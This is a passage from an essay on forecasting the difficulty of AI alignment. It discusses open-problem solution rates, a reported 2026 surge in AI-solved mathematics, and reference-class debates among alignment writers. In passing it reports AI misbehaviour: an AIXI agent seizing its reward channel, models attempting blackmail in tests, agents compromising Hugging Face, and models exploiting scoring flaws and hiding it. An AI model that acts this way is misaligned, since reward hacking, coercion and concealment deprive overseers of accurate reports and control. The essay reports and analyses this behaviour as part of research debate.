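His claim is also hard to test, because computer scientists have studied most algorithm problems systematically for well under a century, so an open problem can't yet count against a 100-year limit. Many important problems have been neither solved nor proved impossible. For thousands of tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, researchers have shown only that a fast exact method is impossible if P ≠ NP. Counting these tasks as impossible assumes an answer to P versus NP, one of the field's hardest open problems.

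A more direct objection is that alignment isn't a clean algorithm problem. Nobody has stated it formally without relying on vague ideas such as what a system is "trying" to do. Christiano partly accepts this, saying that messier problems are less likely to be impossible but more likely to need a lot of ordinary work. That makes alignment look more like an engineering project, and his estimates of one, 10 or 100 years weren't meant for those.

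The "impossible" half of the argument is not reassuring either, if it means that no method works for systems far more capable than people. Christiano replies that even if someone proved that no method works perfectly at every scale, some methods might still work almost all the time. He also thinks a convincing demonstration that alignment is impossible would make people less willing to build dangerous systems. They have no such clear reason to stop if the problem merely stays open.

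## Checking whether past solution rates still apply

Past solution rates predict future ones only while the conditions that produced them last. The century-long half-lives for mathematical conjectures describe problems that people worked on with little help from machines. In 2026, AI systems began solving such problems in large numbers, and the old rates no longer fit.

### Growth in the number of mathematicians

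The solution rate can also change without AI, because more people may be working on each problem. If Hisano and Sornette's rate of 1% a year grew by 2% a year along with the number of mathematicians, half of the problems posed today would be solved within about 43 years instead of 69.

But the number of conjectures on their list also grew by about 2% a year. If the numbers of mathematicians and conjectures grow equally fast, each conjecture gets as much attention as before, and there is no reason to expect the solution rate to rise. The number of researchers per open problem is therefore the figure to watch.

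Growth in the profession produced no surge in solutions to the best-known problems. djbinder counted fewer than 32 solutions among the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics from 1992 to 2025, which is less than one a year. The most in any single year was four.

### The jump in 2026

The same count has 32 solutions in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the previous 34 years combined. With a half-life of a century, 100 open problems should produce about 0.35 solutions in six months. Mathematicians had already solved some of the 100, but even if all of them had been open when the six months began, the new rate would be

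−ln(0.68) / 0.5 = 0.77 a year

which is a half-life of about 11 months. The list's own history gives a similar comparison. At most 31 solutions in 34 years is 0.91 a year, and 32 in half a year is a pace of 64 a year, at least 70 times faster.

A forecaster can run this check on any past rate before using it. At 0.91 solutions a year, the chance of four or more in six months is about 1 in 800, so even four would have been a good reason to suspect the rate had changed.

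The table shows some of the problems that fell, with the chance that Gott's rule gave each of ending within a year.

| Problem | Solution found or announced | Age | Chance under Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, on flows through networks | 23 July | 30 years | 3% |
| Maxwell conjecture, on electric charges | 30 July | 153 years | 0.6% |
| Navier–Stokes problem, on whether smooth fluid motion can break down | 5 September | About 90 years | 1% |
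| Unitary synthesis problem, in quantum computing | 6 October | 19 years | 5% |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | 167 years | 0.6% |

The first two dates come from The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a weaker result that restricts where the zeros of Riemann's zeta function can lie. The mathematician Tim Santens, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had considered even the weaker result "complete science fiction".

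These five problems are included because they were solved, so they can't show that old problems are now as easy to solve as newer ones. To test that, someone would have to compare the ages of the 32 newly solved problems on djbinder's list with the ages of those still open.

### Whether the ranking itself selects

djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them. Like other measures of fame, this favours long-lasting problems, so the list says little about ordinary ones.

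The ranking may also exaggerate the speed-up. Suppose papers mention a problem 20 times a year while it is open, and the ranking adds up all mentions since 1992. A problem solved after three years has 60 mentions, while one solved after 34 years has 680. The problem solved early may not make the top 100, so its solution would not be counted. A solution in 2026 also prompts many new papers, which could lift a problem onto the list just after it was solved. Ranking by mentions up to May 2026 would remove the second bias but not the first.

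Neither bias is likely to explain a factor of 70. The factor would fall to ten only if the list were missing nearly 190 solutions from before 2026.

djbinder found no support for another possible explanation, that AI is good only at finding counterexamples and so would speed up work only on false conjectures. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

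Another list, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), ranks problems by importance as judged by language models, which compare them in pairs using several criteria, including fame. ProofAtlas keeps the ranks in each edition fixed but drops solved problems from later ones. Anyone measuring a solution rate therefore has to start from an old edition, because the rate on the newest would always look close to zero.

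### Results and attempts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company sorted them into 372 groups of results and had given the model about 4,000 problems. That is a success rate of 9.3%, but not every result is a full solution. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, break the 372 down:

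| What counts as a success | Number | Share of the 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution (63% of results) | About 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete computer-checked proof (42%) | About 156 | 3.9% |

Another 27% of the results settle special cases. The checked proofs are in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026) puts the share with Lean proofs at about 60%, probably because it counts incomplete proofs.

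Even 5.9% is far above the past rate. With a half-life of a century, about 28 of 4,000 problems would be solved each year, so 234 solutions would take more than eight years.

Leech and colleagues contrast the 372 results with a 45% success rate that OpenAI reported in an earlier announcement. A success rate depends on the mix of problems as well as on the model, so this difference doesn't show that the model got worse. Suppose a model solves 80% of easy problems and 5% of hard ones. It would score about 45% on a list where 53% of the problems are easy, and about 9.5% on a list where 6% are. Neither figure can be applied to a new problem without knowing which list the problem resembles.

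The problem lists that AI successes come from have also changed over time. Quanta Magazine reports that by August 2026, the greatest AI successes had come from Erdős problems, a rather particular kind of question. The October results cover 17 fields. Xiaolei Wu, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, found almost all the major open problems of group theory among the results.

The number of attempts affects the cost too. The average result in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* took computing equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100–$1,000. If each failed attempt used as much, each result really took about 32 hours and cost $1,100–$11,000, which is still very cheap.

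### Failed attempts that nobody reports

The October release at least included a total, but most announcements don't. This creates a new selection effect, because companies announce their successes and seldom say what else they tried.

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results", found at a cost of about $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it spent $2,000 on without a solution. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, confirmed failures on other major problems but gave no number. A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1–5% of the conjectures OpenAI tried. If so, the ten successes took at least 200 to 1,000 attempts, and each solution cost at least $40,000–$200,000 once failed attempts are included.

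A follow-up test shows how much the choice of problems matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reports that Alpöge then gave the same ten problems to Fable, an Anthropic model that was already available, and it solved five within a day. This does not show that Fable could solve half of all major open problems, because OpenAI's success had already shown that these ten were within reach of AI.

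Unreported failures can greatly inflate a success rate. Suppose an AI solves 5 of 100 problems, and its developer publishes all five successes but only 2% of the 95 failures. Readers then see five successes and about two failures, so the success rate appears to be about 72% instead of 5%.

Outside lists don't always fix this. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection has about 50 open problems, each with a program to check answers. Epoch stopped displaying failed AI attempts in June 2026. It has also removed problems it decided weren't notable enough, including one for which it had posted an AI-generated solution. Removing that problem may have been sensible, but it took a success out of the record. A rare exception is Left to Solve's *57,410 open math problems, attacked by AI agents*, a public site with a "Graveyard" page for every attempt that contributors hand back, including the reason.

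djbinder's count largely escapes the problem because it measures solutions per problem and not per attempt. A problem nobody solved counts as unsolved whether anyone reported trying it or not. The same is true of Adamczewski and Bloom's fixed list of Erdős problems, 25% of which have fallen since August 2026. Someone forecasting a date needs this kind of rate. Solutions per attempt matter for estimating what the work will cost.

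### How long the new rate can last

Six months of data can't show whether the new rate will continue. If each unsolved problem on djbinder's list keeps the same chance of being solved, more than half will be solved in the next year. But if today's systems can solve only 40 of the problems that were open when the six months began, at most eight more will be solved before better systems arrive. Both assumptions fit the 32 solutions so far.

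Willison quotes a warning that people are now mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion", but the systems keep improving. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that the September effort that solved Navier–Stokes was aimed at every open Millennium Prize problem, famous questions with $1 million prizes. The Riemann hypothesis remained unsolved then but was solved 11 weeks later. A forecaster who had put it in the "no real chance" group in September would have been wrong by November.

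### What carries over to alignment

The hopeful argument is that research labour has become cheap. Alignment has had perhaps 10,000 person-years of work in 25 years, and AI systems could add the equivalent of many more in a short time. The problem's age is also weaker evidence than it seemed, because years of failure by a few hundred people are a poor guide to what a much larger and different workforce can do, just as 167 years of failure were a poor guide to the prospects of resolving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

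The main objection is that a computer can check a proof, while nobody has a comparable test for whether a system is aligned. OpenAI published a Lean proof with the solution in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Its agents had found the argument in 88 hours, and formalising and checking it took 17 more.

A computer can check a formal proof even when people can't follow it. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that hardly anyone understood any of the October proofs when they came out. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Mathematicians still had good reason to believe the proof because it had a Lean certificate. If an AI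 system produced an equally unreadable argument that its successor was safe, its developers would have no equivalent of Lean to check it with.

A proof checker also needs an exact statement to check. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement of OpenAI's result on the zeta function is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so a mathematician can easily confirm that it matches the intended claim. Nobody has written a comparably short formal definition of an aligned system, so researchers could prove a precise theorem about a model and later find that the theorem left out the behaviour that mattered.

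Other evidence suggests that AI is much weaker where no such check exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change.

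Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra's work averaged 65% of that standard and Fable 5.2's averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

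Those scores aren't very low, and they may rise fast. The models also rated their own output above better human work, which is more worrying for alignment. If AI systems can't recognise work better than their own, people have to judge it, and the number of qualified people grows slowly.

Some alignment work is checkable. For example, researchers can measure how often a model attempts blackmail in a test, or whether a new training method reduces it. It would be useful to know what share of the remaining work is checkable. In the earlier example, 1,670 people needed 54 years to do the remaining 90,000 person-years of work. The table shows how long that work would take if AI sped up only the checkable part.

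| Checkable share of the work | AI does it 10 times faster | AI does it 70 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54 years | 54 years |
| 20% | 44 years | 43 years |
| 50% | 30 years | 27 years |
| 80% | 15 years | 11 years |
| 95% | 8 years | 3 years |

Raising the speedup from 10 times to 70 times saves less than five years in every row, while raising the checkable share from 50% to 80% saves about 15. Evidence that AI has become even better at mathematics should therefore move a forecast for alignment less than evidence that researchers can now check something they previously had to judge.

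A forecaster who is unsure whether the mathematical speed-up applies should average the resulting probabilities, not the rates. Suppose there is a 30% chance that alignment's solution rate has risen from 1% to 70% a year and a 70% chance that it is still 1%. The chance of a solution within ten years is 99.9% at the high rate and 9.5% at the low one, so the overall chance is 0.3 × 99.9% + 0.7 × 9.5%, or 37%. Averaging the rates first gives 21.7% a year, which would wrongly put the chance at 89%.

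Faster research can also shorten the time available. Mowshowitz observes that much of the work of making AI more capable is easy to verify, since developers can tell when they have made something run faster. If AI speeds up that work more than it speeds up alignment research, a solution to alignment may come sooner than past rates implied but still too late.

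## Choosing between comparisons that give opposite answers

Even after correcting the durations and checking the solution rates, a forecaster may still have reference classes that point in opposite directions. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) is a typical example. In the book under review, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares group the danger from AI with leaded petrol and Chornobyl, risks that people minimised or ignored. The reviewer responds with catastrophes that never came, such as Malthus's population collapse and Y2K, the expected failure of computers at the start of 2000. The reviewer adds that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, but concedes that someone with such a record can still be right.

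Neither list gives a base rate, because each includes only cases whose outcomes support its compiler's view. To estimate one, a researcher would have to select warnings of catastrophe without regard to whether they came true. The researcher would also have to decide how to count Y2K, which did little damage partly because programmers had spent years repairing old software.

### The rival comparisons

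People use the steam engine, Apollo and P versus NP mainly to argue about how much work alignment needs. Other comparisons are about what kind of problem alignment is, and they lead to very different advice. People who make them include the economist Robin Hanson; Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell; and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control advanced AI.

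| Comparison | Who argues from it | Shared feature | What follows for alignment | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | Yudkowsky | Something searches for gaps in the design | A system is unsafe unless its builders designed for safety from the start | Trained models tolerate small errors that would break a program |
| Ordinary software | Karnofsky | Developers test a program and improve it | Testing is faster and safer than proving safety in advance | Nobody can read how a large model reaches its outputs |
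| Natural evolution | Yudkowsky | Selection for results produced a mind | AI systems end up with aims their developers did not intend | Developers train the whole system, while evolution acted only through genes |
| Aviation and nuclear safety | Dearnaley | Engineers add precautions and patch faults | Steady progress, most of it routine | It needs accidents that people survive and can investigate |
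| Devices and organisations | Hanson | People learn control by watching failures | Failures stay local, and very early work achieves little | A single failure could be worldwide and final |
| Problems with no possible solution | Yampolskiy | Nobody has shown that a solution exists | Look for a proof of impossibility before building | An imperfect method might still work almost always |

Yudkowsky's security comparison appears in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue that builds on one of his talks about alignment. In it, a security professional tries to explain to a philanthropist why writing secure software is a subject of its own. People with ordinary paranoia block the attacks they can imagine, while people with a security mindset design the system so that its safety doesn't depend on imagining every attack. The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic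 Success Curve*, discusses entirely new systems whose builders have no established practices to look up. These systems face "adverse optimization pressures", meaning that something keeps searching for states the designers did not want.

In alignment, the AI itself may do the searching. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* gives the example of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises reward. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that the creators would control the reward and use it to train the agent to behave. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get even more reward by seizing the reward channel. This would not be a malfunction, so ordinary debugging would not find a fault. In *Security Mindset*, elspood draws the related lesson, from more than 20 years of attacking and defending computer systems, that a system has a security feature only if someone explicitly designed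 it in.

Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* disputes both of Yudkowsky's comparisons. Pope argues that evolution shaped human learning only indirectly, through the genome, whereas researchers train a whole AI system directly. He also doubts that intuitions from computer security apply well to alignment research. Developers can double the size of a language model and it will work well, but doubling the size of a program with unused code can cause strange faults. This is fair evidence that training is forgiving, but it doesn't show that trained models never search for gaps, and reward hacking shows that some do.

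Karnofsky argued that developers have often built programs, such as Google Maps, whose results people can check even though nobody follows their workings in detail. Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is not comparable to a brain. Another participant thought cryptography was a closer precedent, because cryptographers try to prove a scheme safe before anyone uses it. But a scheme with a thoroughly checked proof can still fail, for example if the proof ignores how long each step takes to run, which an attacker can measure. A formal proof that an AI system is aligned could fail in the same way.

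Hanson's *An Outside View of AI Control* (2017) compares advanced software with physical devices and with organisations such as firms and governments. People have sometimes designed controls in the abstract, but he thinks most improvements came after they saw real systems misbehave. A thousand years ago, someone trying to work out how to control a complex firm would have achieved little. An organisation that drifts out of control mainly hurts the people who started it or took part in it. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, Hanson therefore asks why people shouldn't mostly wait and deal with such problems later.

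Hanson limits this argument to a world without "foom", a sudden leap in which one AI improves itself so fast that it overtakes everyone else. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that failing on the first attempt to align a dangerously powerful AI would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the failure. Hanson's advice to wait also depended on his estimate that AI able to do most jobs was several centuries away. Researchers can now study models that attempt blackmail in tests, so his account of how people learn control is a reason to work on AI control now.

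The aviation and nuclear comparison likewise works only if people survive the failures. They have survived some alignment failures, and OpenAI was able to pause parts of its development after its agents compromised Hugging Face in 2026. Yudkowsky expects a later failure to be different in kind, and the record of plane crashes has little bearing on whether he is right.

Yampolskiy pointed out in 2021 that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that controlling a generally capable AI is possible in principle. Computer scientists normally check whether a problem belongs to an unsolvable class before they work on it, and he thinks AI researchers should do the same. Some who share his doubts compare safe AI to a perpetual motion machine. But physicists have reasons to think perpetual motion is impossible that don't depend on inventors' failures, and nobody has an equally well-established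 reason to think alignment is impossible. Until someone finds one, we can't tell from a long record of failure whether alignment is like perpetual motion or like powered flight, which people also failed at for a long time before the Wright brothers succeeded.

### Where "reference class tennis" comes from

In the mailing-list post *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote that no past cases were similar enough to AI to allow an outside view of when it would arrive. Hanson suggested collecting predictions of events that people had called unprecedented, then counting how many came true and how soon. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what this reference class would contain when he chose it. He asked why Hanson shouldn't instead use all predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. He accepted Kahneman's curriculum forecast because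 its reference class was obvious and an expert already knew the record.

Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) then made a forecast from four past jumps in the rate of growth: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He inferred that another jump would be substantially overdue within a century and would shorten the economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. Early adopters had gained less from each jump than from the one before, so he did not expect anything like an AI in a basement taking over the world. He also warned readers to expect excuses for treating the next jump as an exception.

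Four growth modes give only three speed-ups, so the forecast is sensitive to details. In the figures Yudkowsky quotes, brains doubled in size every 34 million years, hunters doubled in number every 230,000 years and farmers every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up by factors of roughly 150, 270 and 57. Dividing 15 years by each factor gives doubling times of 37, 20 and 96 days. Most of that range is above Hanson's, even though both calculations start from the same history.

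Yudkowsky answered with a parable, *The Outside View's Domain*, in which Plato's Socrates argues that death is to life as sleep is to waking, and concludes that souls survive. Hanson replied that he had meant only that outside views deserve as much attention as inside views and tend to get less. He agreed that comparisons become harder as cases grow less alike, but saw no clear point at which they become useless. He thought two things can be compared if they share a useful abstraction, and that social scientists know many such abstractions that don't depend on detailed causes.

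The phrase "reference class tennis" goes back at least to November 2009, when Yudkowsky commented on taw's LessWrong post *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*. He observed that many disputes between would-be rationalists "end in a game of reference class tennis". His own rule was to look inside the thing itself and argue from causes. taw replied that even a fairly bad outside view is far more reliable than the best inside view one can realistically expect. Hanson wanted someone to collect past disputes, record which style of argument each side used, and see who had turned out to be right.

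Soon afterwards taw posted *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*. It assigned cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, to the class of things that promise eternal life. It assigned belief in a technological singularity to the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, which taw said had a success rate of 0%. Readers quickly pointed out that cryonics also belongs with heart transplants and CPR, which rescue people whom earlier doctors would have considered dead, and that the Industrial Revolution did bring a new world. Yudkowsky replied by assigning taw's scepticism to the class of "beliefs the future will be just like the past", which he said also had a success rate of zero.

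Yudkowsky's serious reply was that the outside view works when a forecaster has a dozen examples "no more dissimilar to your new case than they are to each other". A reader pointed out that some outside views had also worked over decades. People had repeatedly feared that growth would stop when coal, food or oil ran short, and a forecaster who ignored the details and expected 2–3% growth would have been right. Yudkowsky suspected the reader had picked cases where things turned out the same as last time, and listed nuclear weapons, powered flight and the internet as cases where they had not.

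In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky argues that a student who finished the last three assignments a day or two before the deadline can expect to do the same with the next one, because the assignments are like balls from the same barrel. He thinks the growth of animal brains and the growth of farming, which Hanson groups together, are not alike in this way. If he had to choose a class for self-improving AI, he would use the origin of life and the arrival of human design, which suggest a far larger break than Hanson's examples do. He also notes that people could find a matching class after any outcome. They would compare a sudden local takeoff to the origin of life and a worldwide acceleration to farming, and if nothing happened, they would compare the idea to biblical prophecy.

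Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to end the conversation, and had spent far more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people had. He thought the real question was how well-grounded each side's abstractions were, and wanted to see the track record of people who had reasoned with "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky suggested listing the underlying events as bare facts, without the labels, and asking how much one can infer from them about the new case. A forecaster can follow both proposals.

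### Yudkowsky's definition and its problem

Yudkowsky later defined reference class tennis, in his exchange with Karnofsky, by three features: there are many possible classes and everyone has a different favourite; the new case differs more from the cited cases than they differ from each other; and the person citing the class does so in a way meant to shut down further argument.

One reader objected that nobody who fits the second and third marks could be reasoning well, so anyone who applies the label has already judged that person wrong. Karnofsky had said only that he and Yudkowsky differed over how best to do it and how useful it could be. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky was doing the same thing, because by insisting that a subject is best reasoned about in detail, he was placing it in a class of his own choosing. Both objections are sound, and the first mark is enough to describe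 a dispute in which each side keeps answering with a new comparison.

The second mark is still a useful test because a forecaster can try to measure it. The table scores three safety problems and alignment on four features, though some of the scores are debatable.

| Problem | Could engineers try again after the worst failure? | Can outsiders measure success? | Did engineers know the basic theory at the start? | Does the system respond to its tests? |
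|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reactor safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Boiler safety | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Alignment | Disputed | No | No | Yes |

The three past problems differ from each other by an average of 0.7 features. Alignment differs from them by an average of 3.7 features if the worst failure is final, which is disputed, and 2.7 if it isn't. By Yudkowsky's standard, comparing alignment with this class is therefore only an analogy, even if the worst failure isn't final.

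But the result depends on which features someone chooses to score, so the test is only as good as the reasons for thinking that those features affect the outcome. A defender of the comparison could add ten trivial features, such as whether the machine burns coal. Suppose that on each of them, one of the past problems differs from the other two, and alignment matches those two. The average difference among the past problems then rises to 7.3. Alignment's average difference from them rises only to 7.0, even assuming that the worst failure is final, so alignment now passes.

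### The reference class problem

Philosophers knew of this difficulty long before anyone applied it to AI. *Reference class problem*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of estimating the chance that a particular aircraft will crash. The aircraft belongs to the class of all aircraft, and also to the class of aircraft flown by one company in the last ten years. Crashes are more frequent in some of its classes than in others. More generally, when a case belongs to two classes, an outcome can be more frequent in one than in the other, and either frequency could be taken as the probability of that outcome in the case.

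John Venn described the problem in 1866 with an invented traveller. Suppose that a stay in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. These two rates don't determine whether an Englishman with tuberculosis should go. If 1,000 English people and 1,000 tuberculosis patients go, and 100 people belong to both groups, those 100 could be exactly the English people who escaped harm or exactly the patients who got worse. The share of English tuberculosis patients harmed by the stay could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%.

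In 1949, Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is good advice when one class contains the other, as the class of all tuberculosis patients contains those with severe tuberculosis. It doesn't help with Venn's traveller, who belongs to two classes that only partly overlap. It also leaves the forecaster to decide how many cases make a statistic reliable.

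Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every interpretation of probability faces some version of the reference class problem, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. Someone who divides the possibilities into equally likely cases has to choose the division. Someone who defines probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome has to say which features belong to the set-up, and someone who measures how strongly evidence supports a claim has to say which evidence. People who treat probability as pure personal opinion can avoid the problem, but only by giving up any claim that one coherent opinion is a better guide than another. Hájek concludes that probabilities are always relative to some condition. For alignment, "the base rate is 20%" is therefore incomplete unless the forecaster names the reference class.

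Choosing between reference classes is easier when there are many predictions to check. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* shows that two equally well-justified models can't make significantly different predictions for a significant fraction of a population. If two medical models disagree about thousands of patients, for example, researchers can check what happened to those patients and correct the model that did worse. Alignment is a single case, so researchers have no large set of outcomes to check, and two incompatible estimates of its difficulty can remain equally well justified.

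### How narrowing a class affects the estimate

A commenter on taw's 2009 post gave the example of meeting a bear, which is probably harmless if classed as a land mammal but probably dangerous if classed as a predator. Another commenter recommended combining the classes into a smaller, more relevant one. This helps only while enough cases remain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that researchers solve a problem within 25 years, and narrows the class one feature at a time.

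| Class | Problems | Solved within 25 years | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All research problems on record | 400 | 240 | 60% | 55–65% |
| Those that needed new science | 100 | 40 | 40% | 31–50% |
| Those in which early failures were also very costly | 16 | 4 | 25% | 10–49% |
| Those whose field also grew by 20% a year | 3 | 2 | 67% | 21–94% |
| Those that also involved AI | 0 | 0 | None | None |

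The first estimate is precise but mostly describes problems unlike alignment, while the fourth describes very similar problems but is very imprecise. Suppose the true rate for problems like alignment is 25%, and that chance alone produced the 67%. Estimates would then typically be off by 35 percentage points using the whole record, 16 using the class of 100, 11 using the class of 16, and 25 using a class of three. The class of 16 is best here, but a forecaster couldn't know that without already knowing the true rate. Reichenbach's rule gives 25% if 16 cases count as reliable and 40% if they don't.

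A forecaster can combine the rows instead of picking one, for example by treating the wider class as a fixed number of imaginary cases. If the 40% rate counts as ten cases, four of them solved, adding the 16 real cases, also with four solved, gives 8 out of 26, or 31%. Counting that 31% as ten cases and adding the last three, two of them solved, raises the estimate to 39%, so two lucky solutions don't push it to 67%. The choice of ten reflects a judgment about how closely the narrower class resembles the wider one. With 40 imaginary cases in the first step, the first estimate would be 36% instead of 31%.

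David Manheim's *Multitudinous outside views* (2020) shows how far this narrowing can go. To forecast whether Kim Jong-un will stay alive, someone might start with North Korean men of his age, then move to dictators, dictators of small countries, and finally dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Gaddafi died after giving up his weapons programme. Kim is the only member of that last class. Alignment has the same problem if its reference class must consist of attempts to control something more capable than its makers.

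### Armstrong, Manheim and Kokotajlo

Stuart Armstrong's *The Outside View isn't magic* (2017) treats the outside view as a sign that a forecaster's model is incomplete or that the forecaster is biased. Once a good explanation exists, he argues, people no longer need to dispute which reference class to use. His example is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A government that rewards schools for test scores will probably get higher scores without better education, because schools can raise one without the other. A forecaster who understands this mechanism can also identify the exceptions. A shoe factory won't falsify its sales to influence a central bank's view of the whole economy, because it would gain almost nothing.

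Armstrong also criticises Hanson's growth transitions for using very few data points, which Hanson may have selected, and for grouping events that already have separate explanations. A commenter replied that changes in how innovations spread might link several of the events, and that Armstrong had repeated his conclusion without giving strong reasons. Armstrong's approach turns a dispute about similarity into one about causes, which is progress because people can test claims about causes. But as this exchange shows, it settles the dispute only when both sides accept the causal model, and people who disagree about alignment mostly disagree about the model.

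Hanson's approach did bring progress in one of his own disputes. In 2019 he criticised a scenario by Paul Christiano in which people gradually lose control to AI systems acting on their behalf. Hanson treated this as an agency problem, the economists' term for trouble that arises when someone delegates a task to an agent, and found no sign of such enormous losses in the research. He suspected that even a child monarch would do better with a more capable adviser. In reply, Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* cites Edward V of England, whose protector deposed and probably killed him, and a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, whose chief administrator removed him after 36 days.

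These cases prove that advisers sometimes overthrow their rulers, but they can't be used to estimate how often. Armstrong was looking for rulers whose advisers had overthrown them, and he could have found the same names whether this happened to 5% of child monarchs or 60%. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) made more progress by examining what causes the losses in Christiano's scenario. It concludes that the big losses occur outside the relationship economists study, so Hanson's class of cases, though large and well documented, neither supports the scenario nor counts against it.

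Manheim recommends using several models. He argues that every reference class comes from some model of the world, so a demographer, a political scientist and a financial analyst will choose different classes. A good model can also make the choice of class less important. Tesla's share price had spent 90% of the previous year between $200 and $1,000, but that range was useless for forecasting once the price stood at $1,800. Manheim instead used the prices of options, contracts whose value depends on where traders expect the share price to go, and says he easily beat forecasters who built their own models from past prices.

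Using several reference classes protects a forecaster from relying on one bad comparison, but the forecaster still has to decide how much weight each class deserves. Suppose one class gives alignment an 80% chance of success and two others give 20%. The plain average is 40%. If an optimist adds three more versions of the first class, the average rises to 60% without any new evidence. One commenter felt that Manheim's post had not explained how to judge a reference class, and offered $100 to anyone who could. Another thought the real issue was how to weight the classes, and noted that the set of possible classes has no clear boundary. Manheim doubted that weights were the right answer and expected that combining reference classes with causal understanding would do better. Alignment has no options market, so a forecaster who follows him has to build the causal model from much weaker evidence.

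Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, proposed in 2021 that people stop using the term "outside view" and name the specific method they mean. The term originally meant reference class forecasting, but he had heard people use it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a bias by guesswork, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses still involved a reference class. The experiments that support reference class forecasting don't support those other practices, but calling them the outside view makes it seem as if they do.

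Yudkowsky predicted that people would start calling whatever they did "reference class forecasting". Another commenter preferred to keep the term but say "an outside view", since "the outside view" implies there is only one. Kokotajlo's rule makes arguments easier to check, because someone who has to say "my reference class is earlier AI booms" can be asked why that class is the right one. The rule doesn't settle which class is right, so two people who both follow it can still disagree.

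### Telling an informative comparison from a convenient one

A forecaster can give little weight to comparisons that someone probably chose for their answer, even though none of these proposals identifies the right class. One warning sign is that the person named the shared feature only after knowing what the cases would show. Suppose an advocate can choose among ten classes, and each independently has a 60% chance of supporting the advocate's claim if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. If the advocate names one class in advance and it supports the claim, the odds of the claim double. But an advocate who looks through all ten will find at least one supporting class 97% of the time even if the claim is false, so finding one raises the odds by only about 3%. If the advocate reports all ten and six support the claim, the odds rise nearly sevenfold.

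Naming a class early also lets other people check it. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, partly because the boom of the time looked to him like earlier ones that had faded. The many old mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026 make a wait of a century look much less likely. Hanson's class of earlier booms was also small. If we count two, in the 1960s and the 1980s, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 25% chance of succeeding. Yudkowsky's security comparison has done better in one respect, because developers have since caught models exploiting flaws in their scoring and hiding it, though these cases don't yet show that such behaviour leads to disaster.

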